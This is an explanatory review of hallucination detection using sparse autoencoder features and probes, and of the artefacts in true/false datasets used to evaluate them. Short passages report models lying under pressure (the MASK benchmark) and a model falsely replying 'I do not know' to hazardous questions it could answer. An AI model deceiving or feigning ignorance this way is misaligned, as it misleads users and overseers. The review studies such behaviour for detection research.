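# Measuring hallucination in language models with sparse autoencoder features, and the true/false datasets used to test them

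## Hallucination, truth labels and sparse autoencoder features

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they write text that is false or unsupported by the document the user supplied. One way to detect hallucination is to examine the model's internal activity while it answers. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to split this activity into many thousands of units called features, some of which may be more active when an answer is wrong. Testing whether a feature behaves this way requires statements or answers already labeled true or false, and a measure of how well the feature's activity agrees with the labels. The labels can be hard to interpret because "true" can mean several different things.

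### Hallucinations, guesses, lies and refusals

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term back to machine translation, where in 2019 it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. In work on summaries, it came to mean any passage that the input document did not support, even a true one. Surveys then distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be checked against it. Once models were answering questions without a document, the term came to cover any fluent content that is wrong about the world. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, combine the two uses, defining a hallucination as fluent output that is either factually wrong or unsupported by the information the model had.

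The two halves of that definition can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the text "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Researchers who study summarization would call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but researchers who study general question answering would not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation specify a reference world (the document, a knowledge base, the state of a game), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. Claims judged "unknown" do not count, so this definition is narrower than the older one for summaries, which also covered additions that could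 not be checked. Two hallucination rates are therefore hard to compare unless both evaluations handled such cases in the same way.

Many hallucinations are guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue on statistical grounds that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays after pretraining. Later training does not stop the guessing, they argue, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. A correct guess is not a hallucination, although the model produces it in the same way as an incorrect one. A feature that tracks guessing will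 be active on both, so if answers are labelled by correctness, the correct guesses will be counted as false alarms.

A model can say something false without lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that the receiver accept it. It takes the model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pressures it to deceive. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also limits lying to questions whose true answer the model knows, which keeps ignorance from being counted as deceit.

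Ferrando and colleagues use the term *knowledge refusal* for cases where a model declines to answer because it lacks the information, rather than for safety reasons. A refusal makes no claim about the subject of the question, so it can hardly be a hallucination about that subject, but it can be a lie. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined replies by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to hazardous questions and found 190 that consisted only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." The sentence was honest in 112 cases, but in the other 78 the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer.

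### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network reads this vector and adds its output to it. The running total is called the *residual stream*. In Llama 3.1 8B, a widely studied open model, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. This makes it a natural place to look for information about an answer.

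The individual entries of the vector x are seldom interpretable. Under the superposition hypothesis, as described in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024), a model represents more concepts than its vector has entries. Each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, the directions overlap, and only a few concepts are active at once. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is designed to recover these directions by learning to reconstruct x from a few active units, out of a set much larger than the number of entries in x.

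The encoder comes first. It multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights and adds a bias, which yields one raw score per unit. An activation function then decides which units are on:

f(x) = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds that unit's own learned threshold θ and sets it to zero otherwise. The decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one per unit, plus a bias:

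x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b_dec

Training adjusts all the weights so as to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, ‖f(x)‖₀ (called L0) is the number of active units, and λ fixes the price of each.

As a toy example with two entries and three units, let x = (1.6, 1.3), with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and adds biases of −1.2, −1.2 and 0, giving raw scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 2.0. With every threshold at 0.5, only the third unit is active, and the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. At λ = 0.1, the one active unit adds a penalty of 0.1, so the loss is 0.35. An ordinary ReLU, which removes only negative scores, would keep all three units active. Its reconstruction, (1.6, 1.7), has a smaller error of 0.16,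 but the three active units add a penalty of 0.3, so its loss of 0.46 is higher than that of the sparser reconstruction.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) points out that a unit often has a small positive score when its concept is absent. A ReLU network can silence these false positives by lowering the bias, but it then underestimates the unit's strength whenever the concept is present. A separate threshold avoids this by removing weak scores and leaving strong ones unchanged. However, the loss changes in steps as the threshold θ moves, so ordinary training gives no signal about which way to move it. *Jumping Ahead* instead uses an approximate derivative in a narrow window around the threshold. TopK autoencoders, a common alternative, keep the K largest scores at each token and need no sparsity penalty.

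Researchers usually report how much of the activations' variance a trained SAE leaves unexplained and how much the model's predictions worsen when x̂ replaces x. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) showed that the variance measure can be badly misleading. In many models, a few very large values stretch the activations along a single direction, so an SAE that reconstructs this direction well scores highly almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, and a signal about truth could easily lie in the part they missed.

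### Features, their names and the public collections

Each unit of an SAE is called a *feature*. Lieberum et al. prefer "latent", to distinguish the learned unit from whatever concept the model really uses, and this distinction is worth remembering even when using the more common word. A feature has an activation on each token, which measures how strongly the feature is on there, and a direction d in the residual stream. He et al. call these the encoder view and the decoder view. Hallucination detectors use the activation, and experiments that change the model's behaviour use the direction.

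SAE features come out of training numbered but unlabeled. To name one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and have a language model describe what they share. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) adds a test in which a model receives the description and a shuffled list of texts and must pick out those that activate the feature. A description that passes is useful, but it remains a hypothesis. A feature named "false statements" may respond to a tone or topic that the false statements in the sample happened to share. McDougall and colleagues also note that the field has no agreed measure of the quality of an SAE or its features.

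The features an SAE learns also depend partly on its random starting point. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs repeatedly on the same data from different random starts and counted a feature as shared if another run contained one with nearly the same direction. In the models with the strongest outlier direction, an average of 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In the two Gemma 2 models they studied, 87% and 92% of the top 50 were shared. Removing the outlier direction before training largely fixed this for the top-ranked features, but across whole dictionaries only 44% to 68% of features recurred. A report that "feature 4,211 detects false answers" is therefore a claim about one SAE at one layer, and checking it requires that same SAE.

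Training SAEs is expensive, so most studies use public collections. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 models, mostly for the base versions, which have not been trained for chat. Its successor covers the Gemma 3 family, and according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE for a base model now has a counterpart adapted to the chat model. These counterparts matter for work on hallucination because the answers that need checking usually come from the chat model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a page on the website Neuronpedia, offers a public demonstration. Other collections cover Llama 3.1 8B (He and colleagues) and seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series (the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope*, 2026).

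| Collection | Described by | Models | Layers | Features per SAE | Activation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | all for 2B and 9B; three for 27B | about 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | all, with more sizes at four layers | about 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
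| Llama Scope | He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | all 32 | 32,000 or 128,000 | TopK in training, then JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | the Qwen Team | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | all | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK, with K = 50 or 100 |

*Steering* puts a feature's direction to use. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the residual stream x with

x + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. In the toy case above, α = −2 along d₃ would switch the third unit off and leave only (0.4, −0.3), the part that the SAE failed to rebuild. In a real example from the Qwen Team, a model prompted in English drifted into Chinese. The team found a highly active feature for Chinese text and suppressed it, which stopped the drift. Steering tests whether changing a feature's strength changes the output, not whether the feature predicts an error. Ferrando and colleagues used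 coefficients about twice the length of the residual-stream vector, and an intervention that large may well disturb more than its target.

### Probes and the AUROC

The standard rival to a feature is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the label from the raw activations. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, h is the residual stream at the last token of a statement, μ is the average of h over the training examples, and the probe computes

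p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(h − μ)))

Training finds the weights w, which form a vector in the same space as h. If true and false statements separate along this vector, researchers call it a *truth direction*. Researchers usually use the last token because, in these models, it is the only one whose activation can depend on the whole statement.

An *SAE probe* uses only the activations of one or a few features. A feature has a value on every token, but an answer needs a single score, so the values must be pooled. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, take the largest value within a span of tokens. The simplest probe then flags an answer if the pooled activation exceeds a cutoff. Its one feature can be inspected, and it seems less prone to overfitting than a probe with 4,096 weights. That advantage is a little smaller than it looks, because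 someone chose the feature from perhaps 100,000 candidates, a few of which will match the labels of a small dataset by chance.

Both kinds of probe give scores, which are usually evaluated by their *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers the scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one, and the hallucinated answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

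Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector ranks the cases backwards. For example, a standard deception probe scored 0.12 on the hazardous questions that Al Zami and colleagues studied. An AUROC should be reported with its sample size, because in a sample as small as the one above, reversing the order of a single pair changes the result by 0.11.

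The measure also doesn't show where to set the cutoff. In the worked example, a cutoff of 0.45 catches two of the three hallucinations but wrongly flags one correct answer in three, a rate few people would accept in practice. Al Zami and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which a probe at the model's middle layer ranked the lies about hazardous questions well but caught none of them at a cutoff strict enough to flag only 1% of ordinary answers.

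### Four things a truth label may record

All these scores depend on the labels, and datasets in this field use at least four kinds.

Some labels record whether a statement that the model reads is true. "The city of Paris is in France" is true whichever model reads it, so the same labels can be used for every model. Other labels record whether the model's own answer is correct, judged against an accepted answer, and these have to be made again for each model. Poulis and colleagues treat these as separate lines of research, input truth and output truth. A third kind of label records whether a supplied text supports the answer, regardless of the facts. A fourth records whether the model knows the subject. Ferrando and colleagues asked models for facts about players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every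 one wrong, and discarded the rest. They concede that a model may guess a fact about a subject it does not know, or know a subject but miss the particular facts they asked for.

An example shows how the four differ. Suppose a model reads a passage that wrongly says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse, and then has to name the winner. Suppose the model has also answered several questions about Murakami correctly on other occasions, so he counts as a known subject. The model might answer either Murakami or Fosse.

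| What the label records | The model answers "Murakami" | The model answers "Fosse" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the statement read | false | false |
| Correctness of the answer given | incorrect | correct |
| Support by the supplied text | supported | contradicted |
| Whether the model knows the subject, Murakami | known | known |

Any two rows differ in at least one column if "false", "incorrect" and "contradicted" count as no and the other labels count as yes. When the document conflicts with facts about the world, "Murakami" is the hallucination if the facts take priority, and "Fosse" is if the document does. None of the rows records belief, meaning what the model itself represents as true, and a model may well copy an error from a passage without representing it as a fact.

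A feature might be active whenever an answer departs from the supplied text. On a set of items like this example, each with a false passage, it would score an AUROC of 1 as a detector of unsupported answers and 0 as a detector of incorrect ones. Most question sets pair each question with a correct passage, so the labels for correctness and support nearly always coincide. The same feature then scores well on both, and the data can't show which one it detects.

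## Building sets of true and false statements

Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the model being tested, so researchers have to write the statements only once. They usually start with a table of facts, put each row into a template to make a true sentence, and swap in a wrong value to make a false one. They then balance the number of true and false sentences, add negated and compound versions, and check the sentences by hand. Each step can introduce an *artefact*, a property of the dataset that predicts the label but has nothing to do with truth. For example, if all of the false sentences and none of the true ones contained the word "not", a feature that responds to "not" would get an AUROC of 1. Question sets that come with right and wrong answers save much of this work, but they have their own artefacts.

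### Sentences from a table of facts

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built the dataset now usually called True-False for *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, because they found no suitable existing one. They wanted sentences that were clearly true or false and drew on facts that would have appeared in a model's training data. They also needed the sentences to fall into separate topics, so that they could train a classifier on some topics and test it on another.

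For five of their six topics, Azaria and Mitchell started from a published table. The row for hydrogen listed its atomic number, symbol, standard state and a few other properties, so they could write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false sentence, they picked another row at random and used its value instead, which gave "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If the two rows had the same value, they drew again. For the sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. For example, one statement said that the sky is often cloudy before rain, and its opposite said that the sky is often clear before rain. Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell removed the 48 facts that either checker questioned.

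| Topic | Source of the facts | Sentences | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | SimpleMaps | 1,458 | 50% |
| Inventions | Wikipedia's list of inventors | 876 | 53% |
| Chemical elements | PubChem's periodic table | 930 | 50% |
| Animals | National Geographic Kids | 1,008 | 50% |
| Companies | Forbes Global 2000 | 1,200 | 50% |
| Scientific facts | ChatGPT, with human checks | 612 | 50% |

The shares come from *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), which also introduces a dataset with more plausible false statements. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) used an early copy of True-False that had 7,573 city sentences after duplicates were removed, about five times the published number. Two results on "True-False cities" may therefore come from different data.

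Because the wrong value can come from any row, some of the false statements are absurd. In one sentence, the whale has a tubular snout, large ears and the ability to dig up termites, which looks like the aardvark's description. A detector could reject this sentence merely because "whale" and "termites" rarely occur together. Choosing wrong values closer to the right one makes it harder for a detector to rely on such word associations.

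Properties with few possible values cause a different problem. Suppose someone applies the row-swapping method to the standard states of the first hundred elements, of which 87 are solids, 11 are gases and 2 are liquids. The solids yield 87 true sentences ending in "solid" and 87 false ones ending in "gas" or "liquid", while the other elements yield only 13 true sentences and 13 false ones. A detector that labels a sentence true exactly when it ends in "solid" is therefore right at least 87% of the time. Choosing different wrong values can't fix this, because only 13 elements can be falsely described as solid. When a single value covers more than half of the table, the researcher has to discard rows or leave the property out.

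Azaria and Mitchell checked for cues in the wording by training the same kind of classifier on sentence representations from BERT, a smaller and older language model. It labelled only 54% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71% using activations from the best layer of OPT-6.7b and 83% using Llama 2 7B. However, they always tested on a topic left out of training, so the BERT result shows only that no simple cue carried over from one topic to the next. The check would have missed a cue like "solid", which works within a single topic. Anyone who trains and tests on the same topic needs to repeat the check on that split.

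### Matching the wrong values to the right ones

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose the wrong values more carefully. Their city statements use the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". They kept only cities with more than 500,000 people, in widely recognised countries, whose names were unique on the list, and left out city-states. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one, so the city's name gives no clue to the label. They drew each country as a wrong answer at the same frequency as it appeared as a right one, because otherwise sentences ending in "China", a country with many large cities, would mostly have been true.

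A set of ten sentences, one true and one false for each of five cities, shows what happens without that last step. The flawed version takes its wrong countries from a list of all the world's countries, while the repaired version takes them from the correct countries for the five cities.

| City | Country in the true sentence | Country in the false sentence, flawed set | Country in the false sentence, repaired set |
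|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | China | Peru | India |
| Chengdu | China | Norway | India |
| Pune | India | Kenya | China |
| Jaipur | India | Chile | Brazil |
| Recife | Brazil | Ghana | China |

In the flawed set, China, India and Brazil occur only in true sentences, and the other five countries only in false ones. This is easy to miss because the classes are balanced, every sentence has the same form, and each city occurs equally often in both classes. A detector that uses only the last word can classify all ten sentences correctly without any information about where the cities are. A sparse autoencoder feature that is active on the names of very populous countries would have an AUROC of 1, and someone searching 100,000 features for one that separates the classes could easily pick it and label it "true statements".

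In the repaired set, China and India each appear at the end of two true sentences and two false ones, and Brazil appears at the end of one of each. Any score that depends only on the country or only on the city now has an AUROC of 0.5. A detector has to combine the two names to get a higher AUROC.

A feature that labels all ten sentences correctly still doesn't have to represent truth. Wuhan occurs with China in text more often than with India, so a feature that detects common pairings would give the same labels. Marks and Tegmark consider this possibility, which they call "close association". The problem affects any set made up only of simple affirmative sentences, however carefully the researcher has chosen the values.

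Their translation set has 354 sentences of the form "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false, since it means "chair"). Half of the sentences give the correct meaning, and the rest give a meaning taken at random from elsewhere in the set, so no English word appears only in the false sentences. Because a random meaning may be acceptable and some words have several good translations, Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the list and deleted the doubtful cases.

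The first half of a sentence can also reveal its label. Another of Marks and Tegmark's sets uses the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that aren't multiples of ten, in sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Every ordered pair appears, which makes 1,980 sentences, half of them true. But every sentence that begins "Ninety-nine is larger than" is true, and every one that begins "Fifty-one is larger than" is false. Guessing "true" whenever the first number is in the upper half of the range gives the right label 76% of the time, without comparing the two numbers. Marks and Tegmark also made a companion set with "smaller than", in which the same guess is wrong 76% of the time. When the two sets are combined, the first number doesn't predict the label.

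### Negation, "and" and "or"

Negation can help separate truth from association. "The city of Wuhan is not in China" contains the same two names as the affirmative sentence, but it is false. Suppose the researcher adds a negated version of every sentence in the repaired set. A detector of familiar pairings then gets the ten affirmative sentences right and the ten negated ones wrong, for an overall AUROC of 0.5. Detecting the word "not" doesn't help either, because half of the negated sentences are true. If the researcher negated only the true sentences, every sentence with "not" would be false, and the word would give away the label.

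Marks and Tegmark negated their statements about cities and translations in this way. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) extended the method to six topics by combining those two sets with parts of True-False on element symbols, classes of animals, inventors' home countries and mixed scientific facts. Each topic has between 164 and 1,496 affirmative sentences, plus a negated set, a set of "and" sentences and a set of "or" sentences, for 24 sets in all. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same collection under the name LogicStruct. The negated sets matter most in practice because classifiers trained only on affirmative sentences often fail on negated ones.

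Compound sentences need some arithmetic to keep them balanced. Marks and Tegmark's template for "and" is "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]". If each half were true with probability 1/2, the whole would be true only a quarter of the time. They therefore draw each half independently to be true with probability p, chosen so that

p² = 1/2, which gives p = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

An "or" sentence is false only if both halves are false, so the condition becomes

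(1 − p)² = 1/2, which gives p = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29

Half of the compound sentences are then true, and the truth of one clause gives no information about the truth of the other. But a detector can still reach 79% accuracy on the "and" set by using only the first clause. That clause is false in 29% of sentences, which makes the whole sentence false, so the detector correctly outputs "false". In the other 71% it outputs "true", which is correct when the second clause is also true, as it is in 50% of all sentences. A probe that scores 79% on such a set may not be detecting whether the whole sentence is true.

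In everyday English, "either A or B" can suggest that only one of the two holds, but under the independent draw both halves are true in about 9% of the sentences, and the labels count these as true. Bürger and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in five of their six topics by giving one subject two possible values, at most one of which can be correct. For example, a sentence might place the city of Malacca in either Malaysia or Vietnam. They put the two values in random order. They kept the independent draw for the sixth topic, mixed facts, which have no common template.

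Some models cannot reliably classify every type of sentence in these sets. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models to label the Bürger sets as true or false. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 97% of the affirmative sentences, 93% of the negated ones and 95% of the "and" sentences, but on only 56% of the "or" sentences. The 70B version was right on 90% of the "or" sentences. If a probe fails on "or" sentences in the smaller model, the cause may be that the model never determined whether they were true, rather than a flaw in the probe.

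### Separating truth from probability

A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, and a detector might respond to that probability instead of truth. Probability and truth are only loosely related across sentences of different forms, because extra words and rare words lower the probability. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times as high as that of "The world is round and rotates".

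A fixed template removes most of the variation in length and wording, but it also makes a statement's probability follow its truth much more closely. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it, and found 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the translations. On these sets, a detector of probable text would look like an excellent detector of truth. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false.

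To test the alternative directly, Marks and Tegmark built a set, *likely*, whose labels depend on probability and not on truth. They had LLaMA-13B write passages of up to 100 tokens on any subject. For the last token, they took either the model's most probable choice or its hundredth most probable, and labeled each passage accordingly. The set has 10,000 passages. Many are fragments, such as the start of a market report, that are neither true nor false.

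Probes trained on this set did well on the translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some of the sets where they diverge. Probes trained on true and false statements must therefore detect something besides probability.

The separation was less clean when Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of LLaMA-2-13B along a probe's direction to see whether the model would label false translations as true. A direction learned from the city statements and their negations had 85% of the effect of replacing the false translations with true ones, and a direction learned from *likely* had 70%. They suggest that the close link between truth and probability in the translations may explain this, but a test on the negated translations would have been more convincing.

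### Adapting CommonClaim and CounterFact

Sets with a single template are tidy but narrow, so Marks and Tegmark also adapted two larger, messier collections for testing. CommonClaim contains 20,000 statements that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled as true, false or neither. Marks and Tegmark kept only those that the labellers agreed were true or agreed were false, then removed true statements until the classes were balanced, which left 4,450. This excludes statements that are neither true nor false, which a model may well produce.

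CommonClaim's statements don't follow a template that a detector could exploit, but they aren't paired with their opposites either, so particular phrases can appear more often with one label. For example, "Contrary to popular belief, the platypuses are not venomous" is labelled false (male platypuses are venomous). If "contrary to popular belief" usually introduces a falsehood in this set, a detector that responds to the phrase will score higher. Some labels are also debatable, such as "true" for "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable". The full-precision models that Fu and colleagues tested agreed with the labels only 75% to 87% of the time, compared with 95% or more on simple affirmative sentences. Part of that gap probably comes from ambiguous statements, so a detector that scores below 90% on CommonClaim may be better than it seems.

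CounterFact consists of facts with suggested false substitutes. Marks and Tegmark took the items that form complete sentences and kept a true and a false version of each, about 32,000 statements in total. For example, "Michel Denisot spoke the language French" is true, and the version with "Russian" is false. Since both versions share a subject, the name alone cannot predict the label. Unlike the city set, however, this adaptation does not match how often a value appears as a wrong answer to how often it appears as a right one. A high score is therefore hard to trust without first counting how often each ending is true.

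They also added a full stop to every CounterFact sentence because they read the activations at the final punctuation mark. When they read them at the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by word, with all the sentences ending in "China" together whether or not they were true. Bürger and colleagues also end every statement with a full stop, so that they always measure the same token.

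### Question sets that supply the answers

Question sets can provide true/false items too. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, join each question from TruthfulQA or a multiple-choice exam to one of its candidate answers and label the pair by whether the answer is right. Using every option from a four-option exam makes three quarters of the items false, so the researcher has to sample one wrong option per question or allow for the imbalance. The label also has a slightly different meaning, because it records whether an answer supplied by the dataset, not chosen by the model, is correct. Marks and Tegmark exclude pairs such as "What country is Paris in? France" from their sets because a question followed by a name is not a statement.

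For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?", that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They tested the first batch on GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them. Each of the 817 questions has a list of true and false answers with a supporting source, and checks by two outside researchers suggested disagreement with 6% to 7% of the answers.

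In TruthfulQA the false answer is often the familiar one. Many people have read that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so a detector of familiar or probable text will tend to rank the false answer above the true one. This guards against detectors that only track probability, but answers that sound like folklore are usually false. A detector could therefore do well by recognising superstitions and be useless on invented dates. Lin and colleagues also count "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false. That makes sense for scoring a model's behaviour, but "No comment" contains no claim to label as true. The simplest way to turn the dataset into true and false statements is to use one true and one false answer per question and leave out the noncommittal ones.

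*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) provides 185,445 claims about subjects in Wikipedia. Annotators saw a sentence from the introduction of a popular page and wrote claims based on it. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, by replacing something with a similar or dissimilar thing, or by making them more general or more specific. During trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so the researchers made the interface highlight altered claims containing the word. This discouraged the habit but did not prevent it, so counting how often "not" occurs under each label is still worthwhile.

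In the second stage of building FEVER, annotators who had not seen the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They had to judge claims by the evidence in Wikipedia, not by their own knowledge. The guidelines recommend "not enough information" for "Shakira is Canadian", even beside a sentence that calls her Colombian, because a person can have two nationalities. Azaria and Mitchell decided against using FEVER partly because its claims are not clearly true or false without a passage and are not divided by topic.

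To reduce FEVER's three labels to two, one can either group the undecided claims with the refuted ones or drop them. *TRUE* (2022), a study of methods for checking factual consistency, groups them, counting only supported claims as consistent. This is reasonable for testing whether a text supports a claim, but it makes poor truth labels, because a claim that Wikipedia does not settle may still be true. Dropping the undecided claims is safer for truth labels. This leaves 80,035 supported and 29,775 refuted claims in the training split, so a detector that always answers "true" is right 73% of the time. The development split is balanced, with 3,333 of each.

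### Hallucinated answers written by another model

For *HaluEval* (2023), Li, Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT write the wrong answers. Each of the 10,000 question-answering items starts with a passage, a question and the right answer, taken from an existing dataset. The instructions to ChatGPT described four kinds of error: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, and drawing a conclusion that the passage does not support. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers per question, then chose the more plausible one. To turn an item into a true/false test, Li and colleagues picked either the right or the hallucinated answer at random and asked a model whether that answer contained a hallucination.

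One example in the instructions to ChatGPT is close to ideal. The right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the wrong one is "U.S. Highway 70", so the two have the same form and length. But the instructions also allow the hallucinated answer to be about five words longer than the right one, and ChatGPT seems to have often exceeded that limit. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that the hallucinated answers average 66 characters and the right ones 14, a difference of eight or nine English words. About 90% of the right answers have fewer than 25 characters, but only 5% of the hallucinated ones do.

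A detector that only counts characters can use this gap. If it flags every answer of 25 characters or more, it catches 95% of the hallucinations and passes 90% of the right answers, for an accuracy of 92.5% on a balanced sample. In Li and colleagues' test, ChatGPT scored 63% and the best model, Claude 2, scored 70%. A feature that is active on long answers, or on full sentences rather than bare names, could therefore look like a better hallucination detector than either model.

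The same flaw has appeared in newer data. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings and found that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, so any shorter answer was faithful. Similar shares of the two groups contained a number, 71% of the hallucinated answers and 67% of the faithful ones.

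*Chainpoll* warns that a detector that relies on length would not work on hallucinations that arise naturally. But *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that a Mistral model's own incorrect answers were also longer on average, and that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. Length may therefore be a crude but real warning sign in ordinary use. Still, tracking length is not evidence that a feature represents truth, and such a feature would also flag long correct answers. The best fix is to write wrong answers of the same type and length as the right ones. With an existing set, the researcher can keep only pairs of similar length, or report the AUROC of length alone beside that of the feature.

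HaluEval can also be used without showing the model a prepared answer. *CHORD* (2026) gives the model only the passage and the question, then judges the answer it writes using the dataset's right and hallucinated answers as references.

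## Labelling a model's own answers as right or wrong

A hallucination is something a model writes, so a detector has to work on the model's own answers. To label these, researchers usually ask the model questions with known answers, collect one or more replies to each, set aside the refusals, and compare the rest with the accepted answers using a string-matching rule or a second language model. A person then checks a sample. These labelling choices can change a detector's score as much as switching detectors would.

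### Text a model reads and text it writes

Swapping values in a table can produce a false statement that the model would almost never write. A model's own errors are different, because most of them were probable continuations of the text before them. Azaria and Mitchell describe three ways in which they arise. A model writes one token at a time and cannot go back, so it may begin a sentence that has no true ending. For example, after writing that the town of Tiztoutine is in "the republic of", it can't finish correctly, because the town is in Morocco, a kingdom. Several correct endings may also split the probability between them, leaving a wrong ending more probable than any one of them. Finally, random sampling sometimes picks an improbable word. In all three cases, the activations might still indicate that the finished sentence is false. But if the model had no information and guessed,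 uncertainty may be all there is to detect.

Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe, SAPLMA, on statements that OPT-6.7b read and sentences that it wrote. SAPLMA is a small neural network with three hidden layers that takes the activations from one layer of the language model. The 71% accuracy mentioned earlier, for statements the model read, came from layer 20. For the written sentences, Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b true statements and had it write the sentence after each one. Three people checked the results by web search, which yielded 245 labelled sentences. SAPLMA reached only 64% accuracy on these, and layer 28 worked best.

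Much of that drop came from the cutoff. SAPLMA classified about 70% of the sentences as true, while the human judges judged 49% to be true. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter cutoff, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%, the same as for statements the model read. The labels were also less clear-cut than those in True-False. For example, all three judges marked a sentence as false because it said Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that this is true in winter.

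### Choosing questions of the right difficulty

Three question sets are common sources of labels. TriviaQA takes its questions from trivia and quiz-league websites and lists alternative names for each answer. PopQA consists largely of "who" questions, and researchers can rank the people in it by Wikipedia page views to compare famous people with obscure ones. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010.

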